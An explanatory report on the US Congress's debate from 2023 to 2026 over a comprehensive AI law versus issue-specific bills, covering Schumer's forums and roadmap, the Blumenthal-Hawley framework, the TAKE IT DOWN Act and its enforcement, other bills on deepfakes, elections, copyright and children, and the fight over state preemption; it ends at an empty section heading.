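# Comprehensive AI legislation or issue-specific bills: the debate in the US Congress

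## The Senate's attempt at a comprehensive AI law, 2023 to 2024

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have disagreed about what form federal rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should take. Some want one broad statute. Others prefer separate bills on particular problems, such as sexual deepfakes, faked election material or children's use of chatbots, and some think existing laws and agencies can handle most of the problems. So far only targeted measures have become law. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI that members have introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

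People who favor a broad law argue that it would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and increase public trust in AI, which would also help the industry. Opponents answer that companies already regulate themselves, that agencies can apply existing laws, and that new rules would burden small firms most while China catches up. Some analysts argue that regulation and innovation are compatible, and prefer flexible rules fitted to each use of AI.

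### What "comprehensive" means, and how a bill passes

"Comprehensive" has had three meanings in this debate. It can mean a law that applies to all uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act does by sorting systems into risk categories. It can mean one large bill that covers many AI issues, from copyright to elections to jobs. Or it can mean a law that sets up a general regulator for the most powerful models, which might not mention deepfakes or hiring. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) counted three rival "comprehensive" schemes in Congress that October, two in the Senate and one in the House. A narrow, or issue-specific, bill deals with one harm or one use of AI.

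A broad bill can stall at more points than a narrow one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a bill, once introduced, usually goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair picks the few bills that will get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Leaders then have to find floor time. House rules let a majority move fairly quickly, but in the Senate a minority can prolong debate unless three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, vote to end it. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress rarely musters the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto. A bill that has not completed this process by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors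 have to start again.

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 with 51 seats, so an AI law needed at least nine Republican votes there. Committee boundaries were also a difficulty, because the Senate nearly always sends a bill to the single committee whose subject predominates in it, and AI touches commerce, the courts, labor, defense and elections.

### Schumer's framework of June 2023

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, tried to get around both problems. On June 21, 2023, he launched his SAFE Innovation Framework in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), he and his staff had spent months talking to more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates.

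Innovation came first in the framework, as its "north star". Schumer argued for safety rules on the grounds that innovation will slow or stop if people think AI is unsafe and distrust it. The letters of SAFE stood for the other four parts.

- **Security** meant protection against foreign adversaries and criminal groups who might use AI, and also job security. Schumer compared AI with globalization, which he said had raised wealth overall while costing tens of millions of jobs, and which Congress had been far too slow to respond to.
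- **Accountability** covered companies that use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or bring racial bias into hiring. He put payment for writers, musicians and artists here as well.
- **Foundations** meant democratic institutions, above all elections. He warned that fabricated footage of candidates could spread as early as the 2024 campaign.
- **Explainability** meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer rather than another. Schumer admitted that even experts often cannot tell, and he did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, so he left it to companies and researchers to find a method.

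These were headings and questions. Schumer asked, for instance, how much the government should spend on AI and how to balance private and open systems, but he answered neither question. He proposed no regulator or penalties.

The rest of the speech was about procedure. Schumer said Congress had decades of experience with labor and health care but was starting almost from scratch on AI, and experts weren't sure which questions to ask. In an ordinary hearing, each member gets five minutes to ask about any subject, and he argued that the technology would change before Congress could act that way. So he would invite experts with opposing views to debate in front of senators at a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he said would do "years of work in a matter of months". He named Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, to lead the effort with him.

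Schumer said the group would "work very hard to come up with comprehensive legislation". He meant something closest to a law covering a large bundle of issues, since he immediately added that it might be "exceedingly difficult for legislation to tackle every single issue" and that success was not guaranteed. He thought partial agreement would still be worth having. When asked for a timeline, he said months, not years.

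### The nine forums

The prepared text of the speech, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, lists ten planned topics. The senators added elections, merged some of the planned topics, and held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. The first was an opening session, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and policing, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part, according to *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the report by Schumer and his three colleagues in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

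The first forum got nearly all the attention. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, along with the heads of the AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. About half of the 31 people on the attendance list came from technology companies. Schumer told The Washington Times (2023) that more than 60 senators attended, and he called writing an AI law perhaps the hardest thing they had ever undertaken. Senator Maria Cantwell told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that everyone in the room raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government had a role to play.

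Reporters could not attend, and senators could not question the executives directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to reporters that big technology companies were getting "special treatment" (Axios, *CEOs tell senators*, 2023). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the executives questioned in open hearings. He also told NBC that it was wrong to treat "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a source of wisdom about their own regulation (Fortune, 2023). Schumer defended the meeting by saying that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject.

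The later forums had a different mix of participants. Five of the 15 participants at the workforce session came from unions and four from companies. The session on long-term risks included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who have warned of catastrophe, as well as Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado, who are much more optimistic.

Participants in the forums, which were meant to build consensus, agreed much more easily on spending than on rules. Everyone at the innovation forum supported a steep rise in federal research money. At the forum on long-term risks, according to the senators' own summary, participants "varied substantially" in how worried they were and mostly agreed that more research was necessary.

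### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023

On September 8, five days before the first forum, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their own framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which had already held two hearings on AI.

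Their text, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, has five parts. The first and most ambitious is licensing. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to run programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to keep the industry from capturing the body.

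The second part, on liability, would let the oversight body act against companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other recognized harms, and would let injured people sue. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI output. It would also ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

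Third, Congress would use export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to check a model. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, providers would have to watermark deepfakes, and a public database would record serious incidents. The last part would protect consumers and children. People would be told when AI is making decisions about them, especially adverse ones, and could demand a human review. The senators also called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not specify them.

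Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was comprehensive in two senses, because it proposed a general regulator for powerful models and also covered a set of separate issues. It was still only a statement of principles, which gave examples of models that would need a license but no threshold, and set no fines. But it specified who would regulate, which companies would need permission, what they would have to do to get it and who could sue them, all of which Schumer's framework had left open. Schumer wanted senators to agree before anyone drafted a bill, while Blumenthal and Hawley published a design first and invited criticism.

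Blumenthal defended it at a hearing on September 12. He told colleagues who thought the country had enough laws that nobody would drop safety rules for cars or medical devices just because rules for airlines and drugs already exist (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that general law is always enough, but it gives less support to the case for a single AI regulator, because cars, drugs and aircraft each have their own agency.

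The industry witnesses were surprisingly open to regulation, in a year when several AI companies were asking Congress for rules. In the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supports licenses for advanced models and an independent agency. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, was less supportive. He said that sector laws already govern many uses of AI, and that high-risk sectors could have extra licensing "when necessary". He dismissed fears of an uncontrollable general intelligence as science fiction, and argued that rules would not work without international cooperation because no country controls a chokepoint in AI development.

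Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. The pair's bill to test advanced AI systems did not come until September 2025, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

### The roadmap of May 2024

Schumer's group published its conclusions, known as the roadmap, on May 15, 2024, eleven months after his speech. The roadmap was about 30 pages long, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations in it. None was a bill, and the four senators addressed nearly all of them to Senate committees or the executive branch, mostly with verbs like "consider", "explore" and "encourage".

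The senators explained that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", so they had set out to complement the committees' work and identify areas of agreement. At the press conference, Schumer went further and said the Senate would not pursue one large package, NPR reported in Michigan Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence*. The Senate would instead take up smaller bills as they became ready, according to Mayer Brown's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

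The difference from the Blumenthal-Hawley framework is plainest where the two texts deal with the same subject.

| Subject | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Working group roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A condition of getting a license | Committees should work out what circumstances would warrant a requirement |
| Liability | Regulators and injured people can act against companies | Committees should consider whether existing standards need additions or clarification |
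| Transparency | Developers must disclose key facts about their models | Committees should consider a coherent approach that does not inhibit innovation |
| Exports | Congress should restrict transfers of advanced models to adversaries | Committees should develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" to control powerful systems |
| Children | Strict limits on generative AI involving children | Committees should consider making companies take reasonable steps to weigh the risks in product design |

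The senators did take a position on some issues. They supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and endorsed a few pending bills by name, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data. They also wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and wanted regulators to be able to get the information they need to enforce it.

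The senators were most definite about money, urging Congress in their roadmap to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. Schumer expected to want about as much again for defense. The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that had proposed it in 2021. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the government spent about $3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2023, of which only about $1.8 billion went to research with AI as its core subject. The target was therefore around ten times the current level, at a time when Congress had capped spending for two years. The senators proposed emergency appropriations to close the gap.

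### Praise, and the charge of stalling

Business groups mostly liked the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the responses. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, commended the senators and promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, liked the emphasis on research funding and thought Congress had learned from Europe's stricter rules. It made a clear case for the issue-by-issue approach, urging lawmakers to match each concern with its own remedy, often without regulation.

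Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and that a closed process dominated by industry had weakened the momentum to act on them. They wanted enforceable rules requiring companies to show that products are safe before releasing them. They also feared that the research money would go back to the few firms that own the computing infrastructure.

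This charge is partly true. Schumer had promised legislation in months, but after eleven months he delivered only a roadmap of suggestions. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone meant to stall, though, and committees were free to act in the meantime. The Senate Rules Committee took up three AI election bills on the day the roadmap came out.

### The civil rights position

Civil rights groups objected for a different reason. Existing laws against discrimination in housing, employment and lending apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the groups wanted agencies to enforce those laws against AI systems. Their position does not fully match either side of the debate over broad and narrow laws.

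They did not think that was enough. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach one person's eviction or criminal record to someone with a similar name. He said such errors fall hardest on Black and Latino people. A rejected applicant may not know that a program was involved, which makes it hard to bring a claim even under a strong statute.

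The ACLU therefore asked for new duties in addition to existing laws. It wanted people to be notified when AI plays a part in a decision about them and to have recourse, including a human alternative to the automated decision. Companies would have to audit and assess their systems, correct any discrimination they find, and withdraw a system if they cannot correct it. For some uses, the ACLU wanted standards for judging when the risk to civil rights is too great to allow the use. It asked for equally binding safeguards in national security, where it said the White House's rules had left wide exceptions.

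Another group, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had already drafted a model statute, the Online Civil Rights Act. It would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, create a duty of care for those who use AI, require testing for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation. The act would be comprehensive in that it would cover many uses of AI, but it would not require licenses for powerful models or create a new AI agency. It overlaps with the Blumenthal-Hawley framework on notice and human review.

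The roadmap offered little in response to these demands. The senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and suggested that committees look for gaps in existing law and, where necessary, place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" three times in the document, two of them in the appendix. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, who had attended the first forum, was less critical, calling it "a first small step", but she insisted that every AI law include civil rights protections.

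### Leaving the bills to the committees

At the press conference on May 15, Schumer said the roadmap was meant to "supplement, not supplant" the work of the committees, Ambrose reported. He said the group had always known that the details would have to come from the committees. The transcript of his 2023 speech largely supports this. In it he said that committees must remain the key drivers of AI policy and that he would rely on their chairs to develop proposals after the forums. But he had also promised to work for comprehensive legislation, and by May 2024 he had dropped the idea of a single package. The roadmap was a list of recommendations rather than a law. It may well have been the most comprehensive set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued, as Young, one of the two Republicans in the group, said, according to The Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release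 AI policy roadmap*.

The committees had little time. Shortly before the roadmap's release, Schumer hoped for legislation in the coming weeks and through the fall, according to FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group*. Every bill also had to pass the House, where the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had set up a separate AI task force in February. Any bill still unfinished when that Congress ended in January 2025 would have to start over.

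## Issue-by-issue legislation, 2024 to 2026

Schumer's group dropped the single package for practical reasons, but the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence argued that one would be a mistake. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led its 24 members, twelve from each party (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). The task force published its report on December 17, 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

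At the press conference, Obernolte said Congress did not understand AI well enough to settle the matter with "one big bill", and that it would be "foolish" to think otherwise. He wanted to divide the work into "lots of different bite-sized pieces", according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report*.

### The case for going one issue at a time

Supporters of issue-specific bills argue that AI changes too fast for one statute, so Congress should legislate in steps and correct itself as it learns. They also argue that agencies already know their own fields. *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, by NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already approves products that use AI. In their view, it is easier to teach the FDA about AI than to teach a new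 AI agency about medicine, banking and every other field.

The Task Force also wanted Congress to check whether a problem is new before legislating on it. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Obernolte said that AI is "already largely regulated", and that Congress would not have to define AI exactly if it regulated outcomes instead (Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024)). That is an advantage because a definition broad enough to last tends to cover ordinary software.

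Narrow bills can also take Congress years to pass and can go out of date, which weakens the argument about speed. A broad statute could leave the details to an agency, which can usually revise its rules more easily than Congress can pass a new law. Few supporters of comprehensive legislation think one bill would be enough.

In a response collected in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, conceded that no single law could anticipate every consequence of AI. But she argued that sector agencies mostly act after the harm, and that Congress should instead require transparency and safe design from the start. She said Congress had waited in the same way when social media emerged. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the Task Force had described many harms but offered few meaningful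 remedies. Civil rights groups wanted binding protections against discrimination.

Others praised the report for avoiding a new bureaucracy. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said it set out clearly what to regulate and who should do it.

Obernolte's approach depends on Congress actually passing the pieces. The best evidence that it can is a law on sexual deepfakes.

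### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition that December, too late for the House to act before the Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. The House passed it on April 28, 409 to 2, with 22 members not voting, according to NewsNation's *Bill criminalizing deepfake revenge porn passes House, heads to Trump’s desk*. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

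The Act has two main parts. The first makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning sexual images that are made or altered by AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent and meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image does not show a matter of public concern. The Biblical Recorder reported that publication carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. This part took effect immediately.

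The second part requires platforms to remove certain material and gave them a year to prepare. It applies mainly to websites and apps that host material from users.

1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual.
2. The platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.
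3. If it fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can take it to court and seek FTC penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Several things helped the bill pass, and few other AI bills have had all of them. It dealt with a harm that hardly anyone defends, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), from the National Association of Attorneys General, reports that more than 100 organizations endorsed it, including Microsoft. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had worried about its scope but supported it after changes.

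### The free-speech objections

Critics object mostly to the removal duty. A removal request only has to address consent, so the questions about harm and public concern that limit the crime do not apply. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the duty may therefore cover more material than the crime does. The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and sets no specific penalty for a false request. A platform has 48 hours to decide and risks a fine only if it leaves the image up, which gives it a strong incentive to delete.

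Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted against the TAKE IT DOWN Act, warned of unintended consequences. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* supports strong reporting systems but warns that abusive requests could lead platforms to remove lawful, consensual sexual expression. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include removal requests under the Act in their transparency reports, because it is hard to say how serious the problem is without knowing how often it happens.

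However, there is good evidence that platforms respond to legal duties. Before the removal duty applied, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X (formerly Twitter) and reported half as copyright infringement and half under the platform's rules on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, and none in the other group for more than three weeks. The University of Michigan School of Information, whose researchers co-wrote the study, concluded that legal pressure matters (Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). The difference was large, but the test covered one platform and a small number of images.

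### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The Act does not ban "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, but the agency then warned 12 services offering them that they appeared to be breaking the law by not giving victims a way to request removal.

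All the major platforms had set up a process by the deadline, but advocates expected it would take lawsuits to make companies comply properly (Axios, *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026). In September the FTC was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that ignores them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The steps it had announced by then were mostly letters and guidance, so it remains unclear how the agency will treat a large company that breaks the rule.

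Federal prosecutors have begun to enforce the Take It Down Act. In June 2026 they seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including celebrities and politicians, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. In September a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026) notes in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. But Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and most of the sentence is probably for those offenses, because the Act's maximum sentences are much lower.

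### Other deepfake bills

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. It would extend the right, in federal law since 2022, to sue over real intimate images shared without consent. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in January 2026. That June, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* was still asking supporters to press their House members on the bill. It remains delayed in the House, though there is no recorded vote against it.

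The NO FAKES Act is much broader. It would give everyone, not just performers, a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, whether or not the copy is sexual. A singer could act against a fake song, for instance. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms would have to monitor for AI-generated likenesses as well as remove them on request, and could owe up to $750,000 per work if they failed to meet their duties.

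A bill to create a reporting system for AI deepfakes cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. A few senators had First Amendment concerns, which they thought they could settle before a full Senate vote. These concerns are harder to settle here than with sexual images, because people also commonly imitate public figures' voices for parody and political satire.

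### Elections

The three bills before the Senate Rules Committee on May 15, 2024 would have imposed quite different duties.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban the knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated audio or images of federal candidates, with exceptions for news and satire | 9–2 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require a notice on political advertisements that AI has substantially generated or altered | 9–2 |
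| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices | 11–0 |

Every bill drew opposition except the one that imposed no binding duties. That July, Klobuchar, who chaired the committee, tried to pass the first two by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the bills were vague and would restrict political speech. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, did not set aside the floor time to overcome the objection, and neither bill was law by the November election.

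Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in March 2025. Although the bill had cosponsors from both parties, it has not become law. US courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and a fake video of a candidate is much closer to that protected speech than a sexual forgery is.

### Copyright

Copyright bills deal with the books, articles, music and pictures that companies use to train AI models. Some would require companies to disclose what they used, so that authors can find out whether their work was included. Others would require companies to get consent before using a work.

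| Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | Developers give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data |
| TRAIN Act (2024, again in 2025) | Developers answer subpoenas from copyright owners who believe in good faith that a model used their work |
| COPIED Act (2024, again in 2025) | Companies get consent before training on work that carries a digital record of its origin |
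| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (2025) | Companies get express consent before using copyrighted works or personal data, or face lawsuits |

None of the copyright bills on AI training has become law. The underlying dispute is whether training counts as "fair use", the legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Kudrin and colleagues report that the House Task Force avoided recommending legislation on this question because so many lawsuits were pending. If the courts rule for the developers, a consent requirement would take away their right to train without permission. If the courts rule for the copyright holders, the requirement may be unnecessary.

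Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty thought this was exactly wrong. In her response to the Task Force, she accused Congress of giving up its role while an industry grew by using other people's work. She also rejected the argument that respecting copyright would be too difficult at scale, arguing that the law requires food companies to work out calories even though that wasn't easy either. Her comparison works better for disclosure than for consent, because a calorie label does not require a food company to negotiate with millions of people.

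### Child safety

The Kids Online Safety Act predates the current debate about AI. Its Senate version would give social media, games and similar platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed the bill, combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House Republican leaders did not bring it to a vote, citing free speech concerns. Civil liberties groups had also warned that platforms would hide lawful material on subjects such as sexuality to avoid liability.

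Senate sponsors reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. That December, a House subcommittee approved a different version that left out the Senate bill's duty of care and included broad language overriding state laws. The Senate sponsors opposed the House version. Lawmakers agree on the goal but not on the text, and Congress has yet to enact either version.

The bill was also written mainly with social media in mind, and a chatbot that talks to one child at a time fits it badly. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act to deal with that in October 2025, a month after parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. As introduced, it would require:

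- companies to verify the age of everyone who uses a chatbot, and to keep minors off "AI companions", which simulate friendship or emotional relationships;
- chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human;
- fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

The bill has not become law. Its age check is the hardest part to defend, because a company cannot identify children without checking adults too. Every user would have to give up some privacy, and adults who could not or would not prove their age would lose access.

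### Eleven bills and no House vote

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That same week, the House passed a bill on a related issue, who pays for the electricity that data centers use.

This is a problem for Obernolte's argument but does not refute it. Splitting the legislation into small bills helps members agree in committee, but each bill needs its own place on the calendar in both chambers. A single package needs only one place on each calendar, although it gives opponents more to object to.

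### Three cases

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was written for cases like that of a pupil whose classmate uses an app to make a realistic sexual image of her and posts it online. The Act makes it a crime to post the image to humiliate her, and it requires the platform to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request from her or her parents. The removal duty probably matters more to her, since federal prosecutors rarely charge children. The Act does not ban the app. It also does not punish the classmate for making an image that he neither publishes nor threatens to publish, although older laws on child sexual abuse material may if the image is explicit enough. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let her sue.

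None of the bills in the four groups above deals with hiring tools that screen out older applicants. By the Task Force's test, perhaps none needs to, because age discrimination in hiring has been illegal since 1967. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue under the 1967 law over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people. Under those rulings, applicants have to show that the employer meant to discriminate, which is difficult when a program made the selection.

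Congress could close that gap with a short amendment that does not mention AI, and the House passed one in 2021. Such an amendment would fit Obernolte's approach well, but it would not require anyone to tell applicants that a program had rejected them, or to test the program beforehand. The AI Civil Rights Act, a Democratic bill that would cover hiring, housing, lending and other important decisions, would require audits for discrimination. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the bill "nuanced and comprehensive" in his response to the Task Force.

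In the third case, a criminal uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, to break into a hospital's network. NetChoice argues that cyber theft needs no new laws because it is already illegal. The attacker would be committing a federal crime, but may be abroad or impossible to identify. The hospital's regulators can require it to protect patients' data, but they do not supervise the company that built the model. None of the deepfake, election, copyright or child-safety bills would require that company to test whether its model can help with such an attack, or to report one afterwards. One measure in Saxena's September article would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

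## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to spring 2026

Congress passed few AI laws, but state legislatures pursued their own. In 2024 Colorado adopted a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in the first half of 2025, a quarter of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. The count mainly measures proposals, since most such bills never become law.

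Before states passed these laws, people who disliked broad AI regulation could simply oppose broad bills in Congress, because without a federal law there were few rules. By 2025, the absence of a federal law left state rules in force. The surest way to stop those was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many opponents of comprehensive regulation therefore began to ask for a broad federal statute, as long as it was light and set a ceiling, which forbids states to set stricter rules. Most of their critics would accept only a floor, which lets states go further.

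### From licenses to preemption

The AI companies changed their position too. On May 16, 2023, a month before Schumer launched his framework, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would first create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, called the hearing historic. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he says he can't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted less regulation than Altman did. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for AI at the point where people use it.

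By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for nearly the opposite of a license. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Participating companies would share what they knew about risks in return for protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He noted in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported.

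Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025. Cruz asked him about a European-style system of government approval before release, and Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to the hearing record published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but said he had become more afraid of rules going too far. Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had supported licenses for advanced models in September 2023, now warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels".

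The companies gave reasons for this. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year. He argued that China's DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was, and that states could enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. Skeptics had suspected other motives from the start. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's 2023 testimony as a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation does better to welcome and help shape it. On that reading, the companies' aim never changed, and they only stopped expecting strict federal rules once President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order.

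The wish for uniform rules can't fully explain OpenAI's position in 2025, because a strict federal license that overrode state law would also have given companies a single rule, and OpenAI did not ask for one. Fear of China and a friendlier administration could each explain the rest, and the public statements are consistent with both.

### The ten-year moratorium

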